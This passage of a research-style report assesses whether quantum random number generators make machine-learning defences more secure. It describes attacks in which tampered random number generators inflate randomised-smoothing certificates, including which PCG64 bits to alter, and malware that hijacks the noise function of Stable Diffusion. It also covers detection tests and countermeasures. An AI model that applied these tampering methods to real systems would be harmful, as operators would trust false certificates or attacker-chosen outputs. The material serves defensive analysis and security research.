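| Accents, tree | 86.64% | 86.52% | not given | not given |
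| Brainwaves, tree | 79.68% | 79.4% | not given | not given |

Bird and colleagues write of profound differences in how the networks learned, but conclude that neither source is clearly superior. Their headline gain of 0.92 points on CIFAR-10 is the difference between the best network of each kind, and the averages are equal. They also report that quantum weights gave the digit networks a better start "before any training", but the accuracies they give for that stage cluster around 77.5%. An untrained network with ten classes should get about 10% right, so the measurements must have come after some training.

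The result for the brainwave networks is harder to dismiss. The averages differ by 2.6 points, more than ten standard errors given the spread that Bird and colleagues report, so chance is a poor explanation. But if better randomness had caused the gap, training one of these networks would be a way to distinguish pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones, and it would be surprising if such a crude test worked even on an ordinary PRNG.

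A bias in the quantum numbers is a more likely cause. Bird and colleagues built each number from 32 measurements of the same qubit. If that qubit gave a 1 only 45% of the time, the starting weights would average −0.05 instead of zero, which could change how a network learns. Heese, Wolter and colleagues raised this possibility in *On the effects of biased quantum random numbers* (2021) and noted that Bird and colleagues had not discussed the statistics of their quantum numbers.

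Heese and colleagues collected about 300 million bits from a 65-qubit IBM processor and deliberately left the hardware's bias in place. They used the bits to set the starting weights of neural networks, and compared the results with those from unbiased quantum numbers and from biased and unbiased pseudorandom ones. They found no statistically significant difference. Even if a bias helped on some task, a pseudorandom number generator could imitate it, so this would be no reason to buy a quantum device.

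Neither study measured robustness. No published experiment seems to have tested a defence against attack while changing only the source of its random numbers. *DiffusionHijack* (2026), which proposes quantum random number generators to protect image generators from tampered random numbers, describes their use in generative AI security as entirely unexplored.

Such an experiment would be easy to set up. It would test the same network with noise of the same distribution from a QRNG, a secure PRNG and a fast ordinary PRNG, against an attack that averages over the draws. Both PRNGs would use secret seeds. A fourth run, in which the attacker knows the seed, would show whether secrecy matters for that defence. If robust accuracy is near 50%, a difference of one percentage point between two sources reaches two standard errors only with about 20,000 attacked images per source. A smaller study could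 easily produce a chance difference that looks like a quantum advantage, particularly if it compares the best runs.

### What only a quantum source can offer

Unlike any PRNG, an ideal QRNG stays unpredictable even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. If somebody found a fast way to break AES, attackers could predict the random numbers in defences that use AES-based generators, but not in those that use a sound QRNG.

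An operator who worries about this can combine each quantum bit with a pseudorandom bit, so that the result is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. If the two sources are independent, the resulting stream is unpredictable as long as either source is. But an attacker who could break AES could also read much of the world's encrypted traffic, which would be a far more serious threat than predicting the noise in an image classifier.

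Quantum devices can also produce certified randomness, which a user can check without trusting the machine that made it. A team from JPMorganChase, the quantum computer company Quantinuum and other institutions demonstrated this over the internet with a 56-qubit computer (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, 2025, *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*).

The user's program expands a small random seed into a long series of challenge circuits and sends them to the quantum computer. For each circuit, the computer must quickly return one measurement result, a string of 56 bits. Each result took 2.15 seconds on average, and the limit was 2.2 seconds. Frontier, then the most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit exactly, so a server without a quantum computer could not have kept up.

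The user then checks a random sample of the results. Some strings are more likely than others for a given circuit, and an honest quantum computer returns the likely ones more often. If p(xᵢ) is the probability that a perfect quantum computer would return the string xᵢ for circuit i, the score for m checked strings of n bits is

XEB = (2ⁿ/m) · (p(x₁) + … + p(xₘ)) − 1

The expected score is about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and 0 for strings unrelated to the circuits. Liu and colleagues required at least 0.3 and measured 0.32. A server using only a supercomputer like Frontier could roughly simulate each circuit in 2.2 seconds, but would score only about 0.02.

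The experimenters collected 30,010 strings and checked 1,522 of them. From about 1.7 million bits, they certified 71,313 bits of entropy. The checks required about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or about 35 hours at the combined speed of the supercomputers they used. Collecting the strings took about 18 hours at the measured response time, which works out to about one certified bit per second. At that rate, generating the noise for a single smoothed ImageNet prediction would take around 14 years. Seeding a pseudorandom generator is a more realistic use, since the whole experiment would yield 278 seeds of 256 bits.

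This kind of certification brings back a computational assumption. Liu and colleagues assume that no practical classical algorithm can pass the test, and they prove security only against a server that answers each challenge with either an honest quantum measurement or a classical simulation of limited power. The challenge circuits are pseudorandom. Other protocols rely on Bell tests, which check for correlations that no classical device can produce, but Liu and colleagues note that a remote user can't easily make sure a provider runs such a test properly.

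Certification also offers little to a defender who has a trustworthy generator on site. It shows that the bits were fresh when the server produced them, which matters in a lottery whose players do not trust the organiser. A model's defender needs the bits to stay secret, and certification does not keep them secret from the server that produced them.

### What security agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Quantum networking technologies* (2025), considers quantum and classical generators and lists machine learning among the uses where unpredictability matters. It concludes that classical generators have met these needs for many years and still do. Their output is not perfectly random, but engineers know how to measure its quality and process it until it gives the required guarantees. Germany's BSI takes a similar view.

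Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare go further and say QRNGs are neither necessary nor sufficient for security against quantum computers. A QRNG can still be a good source of seeds.

The NCSC does see two possible advantages. Quantum sources could in theory produce entropy much faster than classical physical sources, which might be useful in simulations. A precise model of the quantum components could also make it possible to detect quickly that a source is deteriorating, which classical sources do not routinely allow. The second advantage matters more for a defended machine-learning model, because an unnoticed fault in the generator could make its output predictable or give the noise the wrong distribution. The NCSC wants research to focus on assurance of both the raw sources and the finished devices.

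## What if the attacker controls the random number generator?

A random number generator can produce bad numbers because it is faulty or because someone has tampered with it. So far in this report, the attacker could only alter the input and had to predict the random draws or average over them. An attacker who controls the generator can choose the draws. The indistinguishability argument for secure PRNGs does not cover this case, because it assumes that the seed is secret and that the numbers reach the model unchanged.

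Dahiya and colleagues recount a precedent from cryptography. In the early 2000s, the NSA pushed for a standard to include a generator called Dual EC DRBG. Researchers doubted its security by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its software libraries. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the NSA had a secret programme to weaken encryption standards.

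Machine-learning systems are similarly vulnerable. Most get their random numbers from a software library or a cloud provider, and few developers check how those numbers are generated. Tampering with the generator does not change the model file, so comparing that file with the official release will not reveal the attack.

### False certificates

Dahiya and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing, whose certified radius is valid only if the noise is Gaussian and has the stated width. If an attacker changes the noise so that the radius is too large, the operator will trust predictions that a small perturbation could overturn. If the radius is too small, the operator wastes computing time or throws away a correct answer. In their example, an analyst searches satellite images for enemy tanks. An inflated radius could make a false detection look reliable, and a reduced one could lead the analyst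 to ignore a real tank.

They tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a network from Cohen and colleagues, using noise of width σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The crude version of the attack replaces the Gaussian noise with noise of a different shape. Uniform noise inflated the radius by at least half for 35% of images, but the classifier then correctly labelled only 128 of the 374 images it had got right with Gaussian noise, a drop that an operator would soon notice.

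The more careful version makes small changes inside PCG64, the default generator of the Python library NumPy. (PCG64 is an ordinary fast generator that passes the usual statistical tests, although Dahiya and colleagues call it cryptographically secure.) NumPy converts each 64-bit integer from PCG64 into a Gaussian number. Eight of the bits select a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice. An attacker can therefore skew the noise by changing only the sign bit, or pull it towards zero by changing only the slice bits.

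| Change to the noise | Images with radius inflated by at least half | Largest inflation | Correct labels kept, out of 374 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative number made positive | 28% | 81 times | 287 |
| Every fifth negative number made positive | 9% | 18 times | 363 |
| Every number pulled towards zero | 26% | 41 times | 349 |
| Every fifth number pulled towards zero | 7% | 6 times | 369 |

The figure of 81 in the paper's abstract describes a single image under the easiest attack to detect. With 10,000 copies and this noise width, no certificate can exceed a radius of about 0.80, so that image's true certified radius must have been below 0.01. This means its vote was almost tied to begin with.

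The shares in the second column are more informative. Cohen and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers and found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% at twice the radius. Random variation between runs probably explains little of the inflation. Dahiya and colleagues also tried pushing the noise away from zero, and the mildest version of this change inflated almost no radius by 50%.

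Making every fifth negative number positive changes only one number in ten, but it leaves 60% of the noise values positive, with an average of 0.16σ, or 0.04. This brightens the whole picture by about ten steps on the scale from 0 to 255, so the operator in effect certifies a brighter picture and applies the result to the original. Across the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the shift has an ℓ2 length of 2.2, almost three times the largest radius the procedure could certify.

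### Whether standard tests notice

The usual check for a random number generator is a suite of 15 statistical tests from NIST. According to the abstract of the paper by Dahiya and colleagues, these tests fail to detect the attack, but the paper's results are more mixed. The researchers ran each test on 1,000 streams of a million bits, of which at least 980 should pass if the generator is good. On the simplest test, which compares the number of ones and zeros, only 299 and 309 streams passed under the two mildest attacks in the paper's table. This test and two related ones detected every attack. However, their pass rates fell clearly only for streams longer than 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits.

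The length of the stream matters because the attack skews so few of the bits. In the mild skewing attack, one bit in every 64 is a one 40% of the time instead of 50%. A stream of a million bits then has about 1,560 fewer ones than expected, roughly three times the typical random deviation of 500. A stream of 10,000 bits has only about 16 fewer, well within the typical random deviation of 50.

An operator could detect the same attack in the finished noise by counting the signs in a single noisy copy of an image. A copy of a CIFAR-10 image uses 3,072 noise values, and about 1,840 of them would be positive instead of the expected 1,536, a difference of 11 standard deviations.

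Pulling every fifth number towards zero is harder to spot because the noise stays symmetrical. The Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data follow a bell curve, gave a p-value of 0.045 on 5,000 values of the finished noise. That is above NIST's alarm threshold of 0.01, so this attack would have passed. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several tests on the noise, each with about 100,000 values. Even the unmodified PCG64 failed one of their six tests at that size, so an operator would have to calibrate the tests to avoid false alarms.

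If an attacker only knows the seed of a secure PRNG, no statistical test can reveal it, because the output still looks random to everyone else. A malicious generator could also produce good random numbers whenever a test is running.

Switching to a quantum random number generator (QRNG) would not in itself prevent these attacks. Dahiya and colleagues point out that even a cryptographically secure generator may not be safe for machine learning, because other software converts its output to the required distribution, and an attacker can interfere at that stage. Bits from a QRNG go through the same conversion.

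### A quantum defence for image generators

*DiffusionHijack* makes the most direct claim that quantum random numbers can defeat an attack on the random number generator. It concerns image-generating programs such as Stable Diffusion, rather than classifiers. These programs start with noise, a grid of random numbers, and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits the user's prompt. In the main experiments, the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the picture.

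In the attack, malicious software on the victim's computer takes over the function that supplies the noise and makes it return the same numbers every time. If the attacker predicted the prompt correctly, the victim gets exactly the picture the attacker prepared. If the attacker doesn't know the prompt, they have much less control, but the pictures still resemble the attacker's more than they would by chance.

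The researchers measured how similar the pictures were, on a scale where 1 means identical. They ran 100 trials for each condition, using ten prompts. Under attack, the similarity was 1.00 on all three versions of Stable Diffusion. With numbers from a QRNG, it fell to 0.183 on version 1.5. The paper concludes that the quantum defence completely neutralises the attack.

These are the results for version 1.5, together with two conditions that the researchers did not test:

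| Source of the noise | Route into the image generator | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's fixed numbers | Hijacked function | 1.000 |
| Ordinary PRNG, no attack | Usual function | 0.179 |
| QRNG | Separate input | 0.183 |
| Ordinary PRNG | Separate input, during an attack | not tested |
| QRNG | Hijacked function | not tested |

The untouched PRNG did as well as the QRNG. Their difference of 0.004 is about a quarter of its standard error, and the results for the larger model, SDXL, are just as close, at 0.400 and 0.402. Quantum numbers therefore restored the normal variety of pictures but did not improve on it.

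The defence also changed both the source of the random numbers and how they reached the image generator. The researchers generated 50 million quantum numbers in advance, loaded them from storage and passed them to the generator through a separate input for starting noise, so the program had no reason to call the hijacked function for that noise. Clean pseudorandom numbers sent through the same input should also score about 0.18. Quantum numbers requested through the hijacked function should score 1.00, because that function returns the attacker's numbers whatever source it was meant to use.

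The paper partly concedes this, stating that random numbers from the operating system or the processor's built-in generator are also immune to both versions of the attack. It ranks them below a QRNG because an attacker might recover the operating system's internal state, and because users have to trust the processor's manufacturer, although QRNG users also have to trust the QRNG's manufacturer.

The researchers also prove that quantum noise has zero probability of matching noise that an attacker chose in advance. The proof assumes that the quantum numbers reach the image generator unaltered, but an intruder who can replace one function on a computer can probably also replace the file of quantum numbers or the code that reads it. Even just copying the file would help an attacker, because it would reveal the starting noise for about 3,000 pictures, each of which needs 16,384 numbers.

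Variety in the pictures does not show that the attacker has lost all control. In some experiments, the image generator added fresh noise at every step, but the defence, as the paper describes it, replaces only the starting noise. The pictures in those experiments varied even though the later noise may still have come from the attacker's random number generator.

In the paper's demonstration of the attack, three runs with the same prompt produced three identical pictures, which any user who ran a prompt twice would notice. The paper still calls the attack inherently undetectable because it leaves the model and the prompt unchanged.

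The experiment is a good argument for supplying random numbers by a route that malicious software cannot intercept, but it gives no reason to prefer a quantum source.

### How a QRNG can fail

A QRNG is also hardware, and the laws of physics don't prevent an attacker from interfering with it. Mark Pecen, who chairs ETSI's committee on quantum technology, says in Help Net Security's *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* that "secure randomness rests on the integrity of the entire implementation".

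ETSI's guidelines list many weak points. Bright light can blind the photon detectors and force them into a predictable state. Radio signals can impose patterns on the output, and changes in the supply voltage can disturb the laser. An attacker who only observes the device may find that its power consumption or timing correlates with the bits it produces. ETSI adds that AI could help attackers find such correlations in large amounts of data, or learn predictable patterns in ordinary electronic noise, although it expects this to be difficult and slow.

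Some attacks need very little equipment. In *Attacking quantum key distribution by light injection via ventilation openings* (2019), researchers shone a flashlight through a ventilation hole in the case of a prototype QRNG. About 15 megabytes of normal output passed standard statistical tests, but the same amount recorded during the attack failed them.

An operator may not get a clear warning of an attack. *Statistical Invisibility of a Physical Attack on QRNGs After Randomness Extraction* (2025) finds that extraction, the processing that removes imperfections from the raw bits, can also erase the signs of an attack. Suppose an extractor turns a million raw bits into 971,300 nearly perfect ones, and an attack then halves the raw bits' min-entropy, a measure of their unpredictability. If nobody adjusts the extractor, it will still deliver 971,300 bits that will probably pass tests of randomness,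 but they will contain less than 490,000 bits of min-entropy.

ETSI describes a related problem in a quantum source that had failed several statistical tests. Engineers collected 27 million 128-bit strings from it. If the source had been working properly, the chance of any repeats would have been about 10⁻²⁴, but roughly one string in 5.5 was a repeat. ETSI suspects an overflow in an 8-bit register, which is an ordinary electronic fault.

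The engineers then added a filter that removes most of the repeats. The filtered output passed 17 of 19 tests, and the other two gave weak results that ETSI attributes to the small sample. ETSI presents the filter as an option for sources used in simulations, where good statistics are enough. It would be a poor repair for a source used to protect secrets, because it adds no unpredictability and makes the fault harder to find.

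### Testing quantum generators with machine learning

If a neural network can predict a generator's next number better than chance, the generator is not fully random. In *Machine Learning Cryptanalysis of a Quantum Random Number Generator*, Truong, Haw and colleagues (2018) tested this on a device that measures quantum fluctuations with a laser and two detectors. They recorded signals at eight points inside the device. For each point, they trained a network on five million numbers to predict the next number from the previous 100, and compared it with always guessing the most common value.

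With the laser off, only electronic noise remained, and the network beat the simple strategy at four of the eight points, with more than six times the simple strategy's success rate at one of them. Interference at particular frequencies, including radio and mobile signals, gave it this advantage. With the laser on, the network had an advantage at only one point, and filtering removed that advantage. On the finished output, the network correctly predicted the next 8-bit number 0.39% of the time, the same rate as random guessing.

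This result is encouraging, but a network's failure to predict a QRNG does not show that nobody else can. The researchers also tested the network on simple PRNGs that repeat after a fixed number of outputs. The network was right 0.55% of the time on one that repeats after 2²⁸ numbers, which is clearly better than chance, even though this PRNG had passed all 15 NIST tests. It did no better than chance on one that repeats after 2³⁰ numbers, yet anyone who knows that generator's formula and current state can calculate all its future output.

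The finished output was also a particularly hard target because the device processes its raw data with the cipher AES, which would hide patterns from the network even if the source were weak.

*Study of Randomness in Quantum Random Number Generator using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Pragash M, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the raw signal. Its networks predict the next voltage from the previous 200 and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. If the estimated uncertainty drops, the source may have become more predictable. The estimate changed when the researchers changed the laser power or digitised the signal at a lower resolution. A conventional test for correlations over time showed no clear difference in either case.

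The measure is still an imprecise alarm, however. The average uncertainty was 0.0005 with the laser off and 0.0081 at the highest power, but at that power the standard deviation between measurements was 0.0167, about twice the average. The averages at 2 and 6 milliwatts were nearly the same, at 0.0035 and 0.0037. The experiment also tested changes in operating conditions, not a deliberate attack. Pragash M and colleagues stress that their measure is not a security proof, and neither is the fact that their device passed all 15 NIST tests.

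### Practical measures

ETSI recommends "entropy zero trust", which assumes that an attacker may have compromised the processor, memory or operating system. The random number generator should sign its numbers with an internal key, record when and with which software it produced them, and send them over an authenticated connection. A monitor checks the source at least once a second and can stop the output or switch to a backup. These measures would address the weakness that *DiffusionHijack* exposes, and nearly all of them would work equally well with a classical hardware source.

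Signatures protect the numbers only until a program unpacks them. Dahiya and colleagues' attack could still happen afterwards, when the numbers are converted to Gaussian noise. They therefore want designers to treat the conversion code as part of what the system must trust, and to test the finished noise as well as the raw bits. NIST's full test suite takes hours, so they suggest separate tests for approving a system and for monitoring it in use. Checking the average, spread and signs of the noise would be a useful start and take little computation.

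A different type of QRNG can reduce how much users must trust the hardware. *Semi-Device-Independent Quantum Random Number Generator Resistant to General Attacks* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that remains secure even if parts of it are defective or under an attacker's control. It produces about 1.2 million bits per second, which is too slow to supply smoothing noise directly but enough for thousands of 256-bit seeds a second. It protects only the source, so the route from the device to the model must be secured separately.

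An operator can also repeat some certifications on a separate computer with independently installed software. If both machines use the same recorded seed, comparing their noise would reveal even one altered bit. Without a seed or stored noise, the operator can only compare the certified radii from two different sets of noise and allow for chance differences.
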